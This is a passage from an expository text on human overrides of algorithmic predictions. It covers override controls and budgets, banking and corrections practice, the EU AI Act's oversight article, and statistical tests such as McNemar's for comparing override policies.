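A list of permitted grounds raises precision if the grounds separate good overrides from bad ones and reviewers report them honestly. The second condition is more likely to fail. The prescribers who clicked "will take precautions" to get past a drug alert would have satisfied any rule that only required them to pick a reason. A ground such as "payslip attached" is harder to fake than "professional judgment" because an auditor can check the file.

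Recording a reason for an override helps with the current case only if it makes the reviewer think again. The records are mainly useful later, when the institution can calculate the precision of each kind of override and stop allowing the kinds with low precision. Filling in a form to record the reason also takes time, and a busy reviewer may let a wrong prediction stand to avoid it.

A second approver works like a second reviewer who sees only proposed overrides and has their own likelihood ratio. In the table's first version of this control, the approver is twice as likely to pass a right override as a false one, so the odds that an override is right rise from 1.5 to 3 and precision rises from 60% to 75%. An approver with a ratio of 1 makes overrides rarer without making them more precise, which can easily happen if the approver sees only the reviewer's account of the case. Leaving aside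 the approver's time, approval is worthwhile if the overrides it blocks have a precision below break-even. In the table's first version, the approver blocks 140 overrides, of which only 30 (21%) were right.

Limiting overrides to selected reviewers helps if the institution can tell who is good at them, which takes more data than most reviewers generate. Someone who got 12 of 20 overrides right has a measured precision of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. A manager who ranks 30 such reviewers and keeps the top ten will be selecting largely for luck, and the precision of those ten will probably fall the following year.

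A cap on the override rate is the easiest control to enforce because it requires no knowledge of outcomes. It also limits the possible loss of accuracy. With at most 250 overrides in 10,000 cases, accuracy cannot fall by more than 2.5 percentage points, even if every override is false. But the cap does not guarantee a minimum precision. If reviewers override as before until they reach the limit, precision stays at 60% and the net gain halves. Precision rises only if reviewers can identify the overrides least likely to be correct and give those up first. It could even fall if the overrides most likely to be correct take the longest to investigate and reviewers use up the allowance on quicker ones.

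A cap also restricts reviewers most when the system breaks down. Suppose a fault raises the system's error rate from 10% to 16%, and reviewers are as good as before at telling wrong predictions from correct ones. They would make about 480 right overrides and 187 false ones, a precision of 72%. A cap of 500 would block about 167 of these overrides, most of them right. It is therefore safer to investigate when overrides reach the cap than to block any more of them.

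### A budget of overrides

A budget caps the number of overrides and lets reviewers see how many they have left. Each override leaves one fewer for later, so reviewers have a reason to save them for cases that matter. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how a caseworker should use *K* overrides over *T* periods.

In their model, two households arrive in each period and there is one place in a housing program. The default gives it to the household that is worse off. When the other household would benefit more, the caseworker can override the default and gain the difference in benefit, Δ. If the benefits to the two households are independent draws from the same distribution, the other household would benefit more half the time.

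With τ periods and *k* overrides left, let *V*(τ, *k*) be the total welfare the caseworker can expect from making the best choices from then on. The caseworker should override when

Δ ≥ *V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of carrying one more override into the next period. It falls as the budget grows and is zero in the last period, because there is no later period to save for.

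The smallest interesting case has two periods and one override. Saving the override is worth the average gain in the second period, counting the half of the time when there is no gain. If the gains that do occur follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 points, the average over all cases is 5 points. The caseworker should therefore use the override in the first period only for a gain of at least 5 points, which happens 30% of the time. The caseworker uses it in the second period 35% of the time and never uses it in the remaining 35%.

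These percentages would be the same if the average gain were 1,000 points, because the value of waiting grows in proportion to the value of acting now. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides. How fast a caseworker should use the available overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not their size. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, waiting is worthwhile. In one extreme example with two periods, the caseworker should use the override in the first period less than 1% of the time. If gains are all much alike, there is little benefit to waiting, and the caseworker should use overrides early and routinely.

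The caseworker in this model never makes a mistake. Every override brings a gain, so precision is always 100% and the budget affects only which right overrides the caseworker makes. But the reasoning extends to reviewers who are sometimes wrong. If a saved override is worth *w*, a reviewer should use one now only if *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* is at least *w*, where *p* is the chance that the override is right. The precision each override needs is then

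(*h* + *w*)/(*h* + *b*).

If a right override gains as much as a wrong one loses, and saving an override for later is worth a fifth of that amount (*w*), a reviewer should be at least 60% sure before overriding. On the last day of the budget period, *w* is zero, so 50% is enough. A budget can therefore raise precision, but only for reviewers who can roughly judge how likely they are to be right, and the effect fades near the end of the period if they have overrides left. Reviewers who treat the budget as a quota to use up may fall below break-even in the final weeks.

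Pokharel and colleagues also looked for signs of rationing in homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. They had no algorithm to override and no official budget. The researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about the household, and counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

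Overrides varied with the supply of places. For each additional 4.4 households (one standard deviation) that left transitional housing during the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would move a household down from transitional housing to shelter were 19% lower. The odds of a move up from shelter to transitional housing were 10% higher, though that result was only marginally significant. When more households left emergency shelter, moves down to shelter became more common and moves up to transitional housing less common. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more frequent in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in November, December or June.

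This fits the idea that caseworkers ration their discretion, but much simpler explanations would produce the same pattern. A household that waits over the weekend may be in worse shape by Monday and more likely to need an unusual placement. The tree may also have missed factors that caseworkers routinely considered, in which case some of the "overrides" were ordinary practice. The data don't show which placements turned out well, so they can't be used to measure precision. They do suggest caution in interpreting override rates, because a rise caused by beds coming free is not evidence that the predictions or the reviewers have changed.

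### What banking rules require

Banks work under some of the most detailed rules on overrides. Large banks can use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they must hold, so an override that makes a borrower look safer can also lower that amount. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach*, part of the international standards for banks, sets conditions for using these internal ratings. If staff assign ratings by judgment, the bank must state when officers may override the result, to what extent, and who may do it. If a model assigns them, the bank must monitor cases where people overrode the rating, left out variables or altered inputs, and must identify who is responsible for approving these overrides. Banks must also "identify overrides and separately track their performance".

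Tracking overrides separately matters because there are usually too few of them to noticeably change the overall results. In the running example, overrides change accuracy by one percentage point, which an analyst could mistake for ordinary variation between years. An analyst who looked only at the 500 overridden cases would see that 40% of the overrides were false.

The standard covers altered inputs because a loan officer who wants a better rating for a client can either replace the rating or enter a more optimistic sales forecast and let the model produce the better rating. A count of changed ratings would miss the second method. The Basel Committee also requires someone who does not stand to benefit from the loan to assign or approve ratings of companies, governments and other banks. This requirement addresses the problem that a reviewer may want an override for reasons unrelated to accuracy,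 which no list of grounds for overrides can fix.

A bank has to judge rating overrides in groups, because a rating is a probability. If a borrower with a 2% chance of default does default, the rating may still have been sound. Suppose staff downgrade 400 borrowers whom the model rates at 2% to a grade with a 5% default rate. The model predicts 8 defaults and the staff predict 20. If 19 default, the downgrades look justified, and if 9 do, the model was closer.

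The European Banking Authority (EBA) requires a comparison of this kind for the model as a whole. Its 2017 *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* cover models of the probability of default (PD) and of the share of a loan that the bank loses in a default (LGD). Banks should regularly compare a model's performance before and after staff override its outputs. If overrides have significantly reduced its predictive power, the bank must take steps to ensure that staff apply them correctly.

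The guidelines combine this test with most of the other controls. Banks should record each override's size, reason and date, along with who made and approved it, and should give staff a predefined list of justifications where possible. They should also set a maximum override rate for each model and act when staff exceed it, but the EBA leaves the figure to the bank. Banks should limit the scale only of overrides that lower the estimated risk.

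That asymmetry suits a regulator worried mainly that banks hold too little capital. It does less for borrowers, who may pay more for a loan, or fail to get one, because of a false downgrade. A bank could comply while making many imprecise downgrades, as long as they did not noticeably weaken the model. Even the before-and-after test is less strict than a precision requirement. Overrides that are right exactly as often as they are wrong would leave accuracy unchanged and pass, although the bank would have paid for the reviews.

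In April 2026 the three main US federal banking regulators replaced model risk guidance from 2011, and the new guidance no longer addresses overrides directly. The old guidance, as reproduced by the deposit insurer FDIC (2024), treated an override as a sign that the model was limited in some respect or not working as intended. It told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and to track and analyze how they performed. Under that guidance, a model often needed revision if its override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved on it.

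The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention overrides. It refers only to "overlays" and adjustments, which a bank may apply to a model's output when the model no longer performs as expected. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and a bank could examine its overrides as part of that work, but the guidance does not call for this. The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative and agentic AI, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

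The main loss is a useful way to diagnose a model's errors. Under the 2011 text, a bank whose loan officers regularly outperformed the model would have had to ask what they knew and whether the model could use it too. A bank that doesn't ask may keep paying people to correct the same error thousands of times. The diagnosis was less reliable when it relied on the override rate alone, because that rate also depends on workload, incentives and, as in St. Louis, which resources are free.

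### The clinical override in corrections

Canadian probation and prison staff can override a risk category on much looser grounds. The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) is a questionnaire that estimates the risk that a convicted person will reoffend. Its score counts 43 yes-or-no items on matters such as criminal history, work, companions and drug use. A score of 0 to 4 means very low risk, 5 to 10 low, 11 to 19 moderate, 20 to 29 high, and 30 or more very high. Staff can then use the "clinical override" to move the person into a higher or lower category because of anything important that the items measure badly or leave out. The category can affect how closely staff supervise the person and whether the person gets parole.

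*Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) examined the records of 15,744 people who received provincial sentences in Quebec and whom staff assessed with the LS/CMI between 2008 and 2011. It looked at who is likely to be the subject of an override and did not test whether the overrides were right. Overrides were rare and occurred under a few specific combinations of circumstances. Frechette and Lussier conclude that staff use them when the predicted risk does not match how they think the person needs to be managed. Staff made the assessments at the start of the sentence, when they might know little about the person beyond the file, which would make it hard to improve on the score.

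Their review of earlier research includes one study, of an Ontario version of the instrument, in which predictions improved when staff could override them. Staff had done so for only 19 people, 2.7% of the sample. A much larger study of 38,689 people in Ontario found the opposite. The override had an AUC of 0.456, compared with 0.740 for the score. Several other studies reached similar conclusions.

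The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a score ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counted as half. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. The Ontario score had an AUC of about 0.75, and the override's was slightly below 0.5.

An AUC of 0.456 is a bad result for the override, but it is weaker evidence than it looks if it describes the overrides alone. Staff can raise only people below the top category, who already reoffend less than average. An override can therefore contain useful information and still have an AUC below 0.5.

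Suppose 1,000 people have low scores and 100 of them reoffend, while another 1,000 have high scores and 500 reoffend. Staff raise the category of 100 low scorers, of whom 20 reoffend, more than twice the rate among the other low scorers (about 9%). But across all 2,000 people, staff raised 3.3% of those who reoffended and 5.7% of those who did not, which gives the override an AUC of 0.49. A fairer test compares people with the same score, or compares the final categories with the original ones, as the EBA requires of banks.

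The review also found that the factors that lead staff to override do not always predict reoffending. The questionnaire may contribute to this, because one study found that more than half of its items do not significantly distinguish people who reoffend from people who do not. Staff who override because of a single striking answer may well be relying on an uninformative one.

Staff also mostly use the override to raise the category, although some studies found more reductions. In one sample, staff overrode the category of 49.8% of people convicted of sexual offences, and 98.8% of these overrides were upward. An upward tilt is reasonable if a missed reoffender does far more harm than needless supervision, because upward overrides then need only low precision to do more good than harm. But when staff make the same change for half of a group, they are no longer dealing with exceptions. They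 may be considering how serious a new offence would be, which a general reoffending score does not measure. An institution that agrees with them could adopt a separate instrument or a different cutoff for the group, and then test it. If it leaves the matter to individual overrides, two people with the same record can be treated differently depending on who fills in the form.

Overrides also cluster near the edges of the risk categories. In a study of 1,770 people convicted of sexual offences, staff tended to override when the score was close to the next category up or down. Another study found this only for downward overrides. The pattern resembles an unwritten uncertain zone, and overrides make sense there in one respect, because a reviewer needs less information to justify changing the category. But these overrides can improve accuracy only slightly. People who score 11, for example, are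 one point above the low-risk category but probably reoffend at almost the same rate as people who score 10. The overrides mostly change how closely staff supervise the person. If supervision changes too sharply at a single score, making the change more gradual would remove much of the reason to override.

### The power to override under the EU AI Act

The law may limit how far a bank or probation service can tighten its own override rule. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee them do several things "as appropriate and proportionate". In the consolidated text published by the European Commission, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and stop the system. They must also be able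 to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III includes credit assessment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Its date was 2 August 2026 until an amendment took effect in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterward, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

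The words "in any particular situation" seem to conflict with a rule that allows overrides only in uncertain cases. A confident prediction about a man with a broken leg is a particular situation, and if the system locks all confident predictions, nobody can override this one. The strongest reply relies on the words "appropriate and proportionate" and on the requirement that oversight measures match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider could argue that a power to override confident predictions is not appropriate where people have repeatedly made them worse. That argument is hard to make because the provision is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and the provider would be seeking to remove the safeguard in exactly the cases where nobody expects an error.

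Article 14's wording leaves more room for a rule that keeps the power to override but restricts who uses it and how. The people "to whom human oversight is assigned" need not include every clerk who sees a score. A bank could let clerks change predictions in the uncertain zone and refer objections to confident predictions to a designated officer, who could override a prediction based on a checkable fact, so someone could still reverse any output. The Article does not require anyone to override a prediction, nor does it stop an institution from telling staff what evidence it expects first. The two-part rule is therefore much easier to defend than an outright ban, provided the software does not enforce the second part by disabling the override button.

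The Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognizes faces, before anyone acts on it. Exceptions apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this disproportionate. The second opinion is therefore needed to follow the system, whereas banks and the child-protection hotline ask for one when someone wants to depart from it. This makes sense where acting on a false match would do serious harm and doing nothing would usually do much less.

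### Whether a duty to oversee protects anyone

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that legal requirements for human oversight mostly fail. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. They include Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI, and a Washington State law that allows some uses of facial recognition only if people meaningfully review high-impact decisions.

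The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but they seldom cite evidence for this, and Green finds that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot. Green also argues that the policies leave the public with less protection than if nobody had promised any oversight. Because a human is supposed to be checking, an agency can adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise defend, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line employee who failed to intervene.

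The experiments on uncertain cases qualify the first part. People who could look things up improved on an AI's predictions in those cases, so oversight can work when reviewers have information that the system lacks. But the second part holds even where overrides are fairly good. The reviewers in the running example have a precision of 60% and raise accuracy, but they still miss 700 of the system's 1,000 errors. Their review lowers the error rate from 10% to 9%, which is hardly better if 10% is unacceptable for a decision about someone's liberty.

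Green sets out a strong case for keeping human discretion and does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone. Public policies have vague and conflicting goals, and officials such as judges and social workers meet situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. An algorithm applies its rule to those cases anyway. Many people also believe that a decision about a person should respond to that person's circumstances, whether or not that makes the decision more accurate. But discretion lets officials treat similar people differently, for reasons that may be arbitrary or prejudiced, and consistency is one of the main attractions of an algorithm. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called it an "essential paradox" of such jobs that officials must both treat everyone alike and respond to each case.

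A precision requirement can settle only part of this dispute, because it can't be used to evaluate an override by a judge who accepts the prediction but acts out of mercy. A court can still check whether its judges show the same mercy to defendants of different races or incomes.

Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify its choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the proposed form of oversight works. It would have to publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. An algorithm that violates basic rights or is poorly suited to the task would fail at this stage, whatever oversight the agency promised.

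Evidence for an override rule would include the precision of overrides and the share of errors that reviewers correct, measured with the staff and screens the agency intends to use. Before the system is in use, there are no real overrides to measure, but the agency could run the algorithm on incoming cases without acting on its predictions, ask reviewers which predictions they would change, and wait for the outcomes. Reviewers may behave differently once their answers count, so an approval based on such a trial should expire unless the agency can show similar results from real decisions.

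## Measuring precision and testing one policy against another

An institution with a precision requirement has to find out whether its overrides meet that requirement and whether a different rule would do better. We assume for now that it can learn the right answer to any case it checks. When the decision prevents the institution from seeing the outcome, the comparison needs other methods.

### Judging a sample of overrides

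Experts can judge a random sample of overrides instead of all of them. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, did this for warnings that a drug or dose may be unsafe for a patient with poor kidney function. Over three years, 584 prescribers at practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals triggered 4,120 of these alerts and overrode 78% of them. The researchers sampled 300 overrides and discarded 11, mostly duplicates and cancelled orders. They judged 85 (29.4%) of the remaining 289 appropriate.

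Six clinicians first wrote criteria for an appropriate override. These covered the trend in the patient's kidney function over six months, any evidence in the record for the prescriber's stated reason, and whether the prescriber had tried a substitute. The clinicians revised the criteria until they agreed on more than 90% of 50 trial cases. One researcher then reviewed the sampled records, a physician checked each case, and a third person helped settle disagreements. Agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa measures how consistently the raters applied the criteria, not whether the criteria were correct. Nobody followed the patients to see whether the drugs harmed them.

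The raters were only partly blind because they knew that every case was an override and that some came from frequent overriders, though they did not know how often each prescriber overrode alerts. A stricter method gives the rater the case and both possible answers without revealing which one came from the system, and mixes in cases that nobody overrode. This is easy with a loan application but hard with a medical chart, because the notes usually reveal what the doctor did. Raters should at least make their first judgments separately, as two researchers did in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals.

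The measured precision also depends on whose overrides are sampled. Cho and colleagues sampled only from the 40 prescribers who had triggered more than 20 alerts, so their figure may not hold for the other 544, who overrode less often. They also drew a fixed 200 overrides from the 25 most frequent overriders and 100 from the rest. An analyst who samples this way should weight each group's rate by its share of all overrides. Weighting would hardly change the result here, because the two groups' rates were 28% and 32%.

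Other hospitals' figures are a poor substitute for a local sample. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For kidney alerts, their summary gives a range of 27% to 87.5%, but their table also lists a study with 12%. Some of this spread is probably because each research team developed its own criteria.

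Rater errors matter most when the precision requirement is strict. If raters judge 5% of correct overrides to be wrong and 5% of wrong overrides to be correct, reviewers with a true precision of 95% will appear to have 90.5%. An institution that demands 95% precision therefore needs raters who are wrong much less than 5% of the time.

### How many overrides to check

Suppose the raters find no false overrides among the first 14. If precision were only 80%, the chance of 14 correct overrides in a row would be 0.8^14, or 4.4%. The institution can therefore say with 95% confidence that precision is above 80%. The same reasoning gives the sample size needed for other precision requirements and extends to samples with a few false overrides.

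| False overrides in the sample | Sample needed to show precision above 80% | Above 90% | Above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 |

These figures come from the exact binomial distribution and give a one-sided bound, which suits a minimum requirement. The institution should fix the sample size beforehand. If it plans to check 59 overrides, finds one false and then extends the sample to 93, it has given itself two chances to pass.

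A strict test can also fail good reviewers. If their true precision is 97%, the chance of 59 correct overrides in a row is only 17%. Even perfect reviewers would pass just 5% of the time if the raters mistakenly marked 5% of correct overrides as wrong.

When precision is moderate, an estimate with a two-sided interval is more useful. In the running example, where true precision is 60%, a sample of 50 overrides with 30 right gives an exact 95% interval of 45% to 74%. A sample of 100 with 60 right gives 49.7% to 69.7%, which only just includes 50%, so right overrides still may not outnumber false ones. For the kidney alerts, the interval is about 24% to 35% if the overrides are treated as independent. That is far below a break-even precision of 50%, but it includes 25%, the break-even precision when a right override does three times as much good as a false one does harm.

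The interval based on the normal distribution works badly in small samples. If three out of three overrides are right, it runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several intervals on simulated scores. With 100 observations, the normal interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also too narrow. The exact interval was wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian one.

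For a precision requirement, an interval that is slightly too wide does little harm, because it only makes the institution check a few more overrides. In the first row of the table, for example, a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating every precision as equally likely would need 13, 28 and 58 right overrides, one fewer than the table gives in each column.

### McNemar's test

An institution can compare two candidate policies by applying both to the same *N* cases and comparing the final answers. Any difference in accuracy comes only from the discordant cases, which one policy gets right and the other gets wrong. If only the first policy is right in *x* cases and only the second is right in *y*, the first policy's accuracy minus the second's is (*x* − *y*)/*N*.

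McNemar's test asks whether *x* and *y* differ by more than chance would explain. If the policies are equally accurate, each discordant case is as likely to favor one as the other, like a fair coin toss. The large-sample version compares

(*x* − *y*)²/(*x* + *y*)

with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probability directly. With *n* discordant cases, of which the less successful policy wins *k*, the two-sided p-value is

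2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] / 2^*n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases from *n*. If *x* and *y* are equal, the p-value is 1.

The test is very simple when one policy is a restricted version of the other. Suppose one policy allows overrides everywhere, the other allows them only in the uncertain zone, and reviewers make the same judgments under both. The policies give the same answers inside the zone, and outside it they differ only where a reviewer overrode a confident prediction. If there are only two labels, exactly one policy is right in each of those cases.

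The discordant cases are therefore the overrides outside the zone. Right overrides count for the unrestricted policy and false ones for the restricted policy, so McNemar's test tests whether the precision of these overrides differs from 50%. The result does not depend on the number of cases in the study or the reviewers' record inside the zone. McNemar's test counts right and false overrides in the proportions in which they occur, whereas the test for private information compares equal numbers of wrong and correct predictions. If there are more than two labels, neutral overrides drop out because both policies are wrong.

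### A pilot with 1,000 cases

A pilot one tenth the size of the running example would have 800 confident predictions and 200 uncertain ones. The system would get 900 right, and reviewers would make 50 overrides.

| | Inside the uncertain zone | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Right overrides | 24 | 6 |
| False overrides | 3 | 17 |

Free overriding yields 910 correct answers and the restriction yields 921. The restriction prevents 17 false overrides and blocks 6 correct ones, for a net gain of 11 correct answers. The 23 discordant cases split 17 to 6 in favor of the restriction, which gives an exact two-sided p-value of 2 × 145,499/8,388,608, or 0.035.

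An analyst who ignored the pairing would miss this. Treating 91.0% and 92.1% as results from two separate samples of 1,000 cases gives a p-value of about 0.38, because the comparison then includes the random variation in which cases each sample contains. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons of language models for the same reason. When the same questions are hard for both models, taking the difference on each question removes that shared variation.

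The exact test is somewhat too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated each version's false alarm rate in 9,595 situations with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal rate of 5%, the exact test's rate never reached 4%. The large-sample version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the situations, but never went above 5.4%. A compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value, never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test.

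In the pilot, the mid-p value is 0.023 and the large-sample value is 0.022, so all three versions of the test agree. With one fewer false override, the split would have been 16 to 6, and the exact test (0.053) and the mid-p test (0.035) would have fallen on opposite sides of 0.05. Fagerland and colleagues report the same two p-values for a study of myeloma patients whose discordant cases split the same way. The exact test still has the advantage of a guaranteed false alarm rate, which may matter to a regulator. An institution should choose which version to use before it sees the results.

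### When right overrides are worth more

McNemar's test gives a right override and a false one equal weight. If a right override instead does three times as much good as a false one does harm, break-even precision is 25%, just below the 26% (6/23) observed outside the zone. Measured in units of one false override's harm, the 23 overrides gained 18 and lost 17. Under this assumption, the results no longer support the restriction, although the p-value of 0.035 is still valid as a result about accuracy.

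The exact 95% interval for precision outside the zone runs from 10% to 48%. The pilot supports the restriction if break-even precision is above 48%, free overriding if it is below 10%, and neither if it is in between. If a right override does as much good as a false one does harm, break-even is 50%, so the pilot supports the restriction. But this result is fragile, because break-even falls inside the interval if a right override does even 7% more good than a false one does harm. The evidence would favor free overriding only if a right override did at least about nine times as much good as a false one does harm.

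If every precision was equally likely before the pilot, a Bayesian analysis of the same counts gives a 99% chance that precision outside the zone is below 50%, which would mean the restriction raises accuracy. But it gives only a 39% chance that precision is below 25%, the threshold when a right override does three times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

When the stakes vary from case to case, comparing a single precision with a single break-even figure no longer works, but a paired bootstrap does. For each case, the analyst calculates the value under the restriction minus the value under free overriding. In a lending decision, these differences could be amounts of money. In the pilot, the difference is +1 for each of the 17 false overrides prevented, −3 for each of the 6 correct overrides blocked, and 0 for the other 977 cases. A computer then draws 1,000 cases at random from the pilot,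 allowing repeats, adds up their differences, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the totals runs from roughly −19 to +15 units.

Each draw has to keep a case's results under the two policies together, or the comparison loses the advantage of pairing. Only 23 cases here affect the total, so the interval is also likely to be somewhat too narrow, a problem Bowyer and colleagues found in small samples.

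### How many cases a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. For McNemar's test it depends mainly on the number of discordant cases and how unevenly they split. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, planned its comparison of two screening tools with a standard formula for paired results. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, the formula is

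*N* = [1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √(*d* − δ²)]² / δ²,

where *d* is the share of cases that are discordant and δ is the difference in accuracy. Setting *d* to 1 gives the required number of discordant cases. For a 60:40 split, δ is then 0.2 and the answer is about 194.

The last column below assumes that 2.33% of cases are discordant, as in the running example.

| Split of discordant cases | Discordant cases needed | Total cases needed |
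|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 783 | 34,000 |
| 60:40 | 194 | 8,300 |
| 70:30 | 47 | 2,000 |
| 74:26 | 32 | 1,400 |

The running example has a 74:26 split, so a 1,000-case pilot is a little too small. With 23 discordant cases, the exact test would detect the difference only about 62% of the time. Another institution with the same reviewers could easily get a p-value above 0.05 and conclude that the restriction makes no difference.

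Planners seldom know in advance how many cases will be discordant. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* addresses this problem for medical tests, where the required sample size also depends on the share of discordant results. The problem is easy to solve when override policies are nested, because anyone can count the overrides outside the zone without knowing which are right. The institution can keep collecting cases until it has 194 of these overrides and only then ask the raters to judge them. Waiting to reach that count doesn't bias the test, because the count contains no information about which policy is performing better.

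### Showing that a restriction does no serious harm

An institution that wants to restrict overrides mainly to save reviewers' time needs to know that the restriction won't make results much worse. A large p-value can't show this, because a small study will often miss a real loss. Treating a large p-value as proof of equivalence is a common mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments, 59 of which based the claim on a test that had merely failed to find a difference.

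In a non-inferiority test, analysts first set a margin, the largest loss the institution would accept in return for the new policy's other advantages. The new policy passes if the confidence interval for the difference rules out any larger loss. For plain accuracy, analysts can use Tango's 1998 interval for paired data, whose formula appears in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for data with missing results.

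The saving from fewer reviews is a natural margin here. The restriction in the pilot avoids 800 reviews. If avoiding each one saves 1% of what a right override gains, or 0.03 units when a right override is worth three, the total saving is 24 units. The bootstrap interval puts the worst plausible loss at about 19 units, so the restriction passes, though not comfortably. It would fail with a margin of 10 units. Both margins seem reasonable, so the institution has to commit to one before it sees the interval.

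### Overrides by the same reviewer

All of these calculations treat overrides as independent, but overrides by the same reviewer tend to be similar. Suppose one reviewer made 9 of the 17 false overrides outside the zone and no right ones there. The other reviewers made 6 right and 8 false overrides there, with an exact p-value of 0.79. In that case, the bank would do better to talk to that one reviewer than to restrict everyone.

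An adjusted version of McNemar's test, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* credits to Durkalski and colleagues, works with one difference per reviewer instead of one per case. If reviewer *k* handled *n*ₖ cases, and *D*ₖ is the number of discordant cases favoring the restriction minus the number against it, divided by *n*ₖ, the statistic is

(Σ *D*ₖ)² / Σ *D*ₖ².

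Suppose ten reviewers handled 100 cases each. The one with nine false overrides has a difference of 9, four others have 1, three have 0, and two have −1. The common divisor of 100 cancels, so the statistic is 11²/87, or about 1.4, and the p-value rises from 0.035 to about 0.24. Ten reviewers are too few for this approximation to be reliable, but the higher p-value correctly reflects that most of the evidence comes from one person.

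A bootstrap can allow for the same problem by resampling reviewers, each with all their cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples each test question together with all its paraphrases. Miller analyzed two reading-comprehension tests in which several questions concern the same passage. Allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error on one test but increased it by only about 10% on the other. When there are few groups, even the adjusted interval may be too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

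The significance tests in the kidney-alert study treated its 289 overrides as independent, but they came from only 35 prescribers, or about eight each. If the correlation between two overrides by the same prescriber were 0.1, the 289 overrides would carry about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the interval for precision would widen to about 23% to 36%.

Repeated cases cause the same problem as repeated reviewers. Chen and colleagues, for example, had several sets of candidate plans for each workflow-planning task, and they ran McNemar's test separately within each set.

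### Trying several zones

The more zones an institution tries, the more it will overestimate the best one. Suppose ten zones are equally good and chance moves each measured accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points, independently of the others. The zone that scores highest will look almost 0.8 points better than it is. Real zones overlap, so they share some of their chance error, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't eliminate it. An institution can correct for this by choosing the zone on one set of cases and testing it on another.

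The second set must be large enough to be informative. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support system for supercomputer users in which a set of rules chooses how to handle each message and an AI judge can override the choice. The developers compared five override policies, including one with no overrides, on 99 training cases and 45 evaluation cases. On the evaluation cases, the three best policies tied at 71%, compared with 64% for the rules alone.

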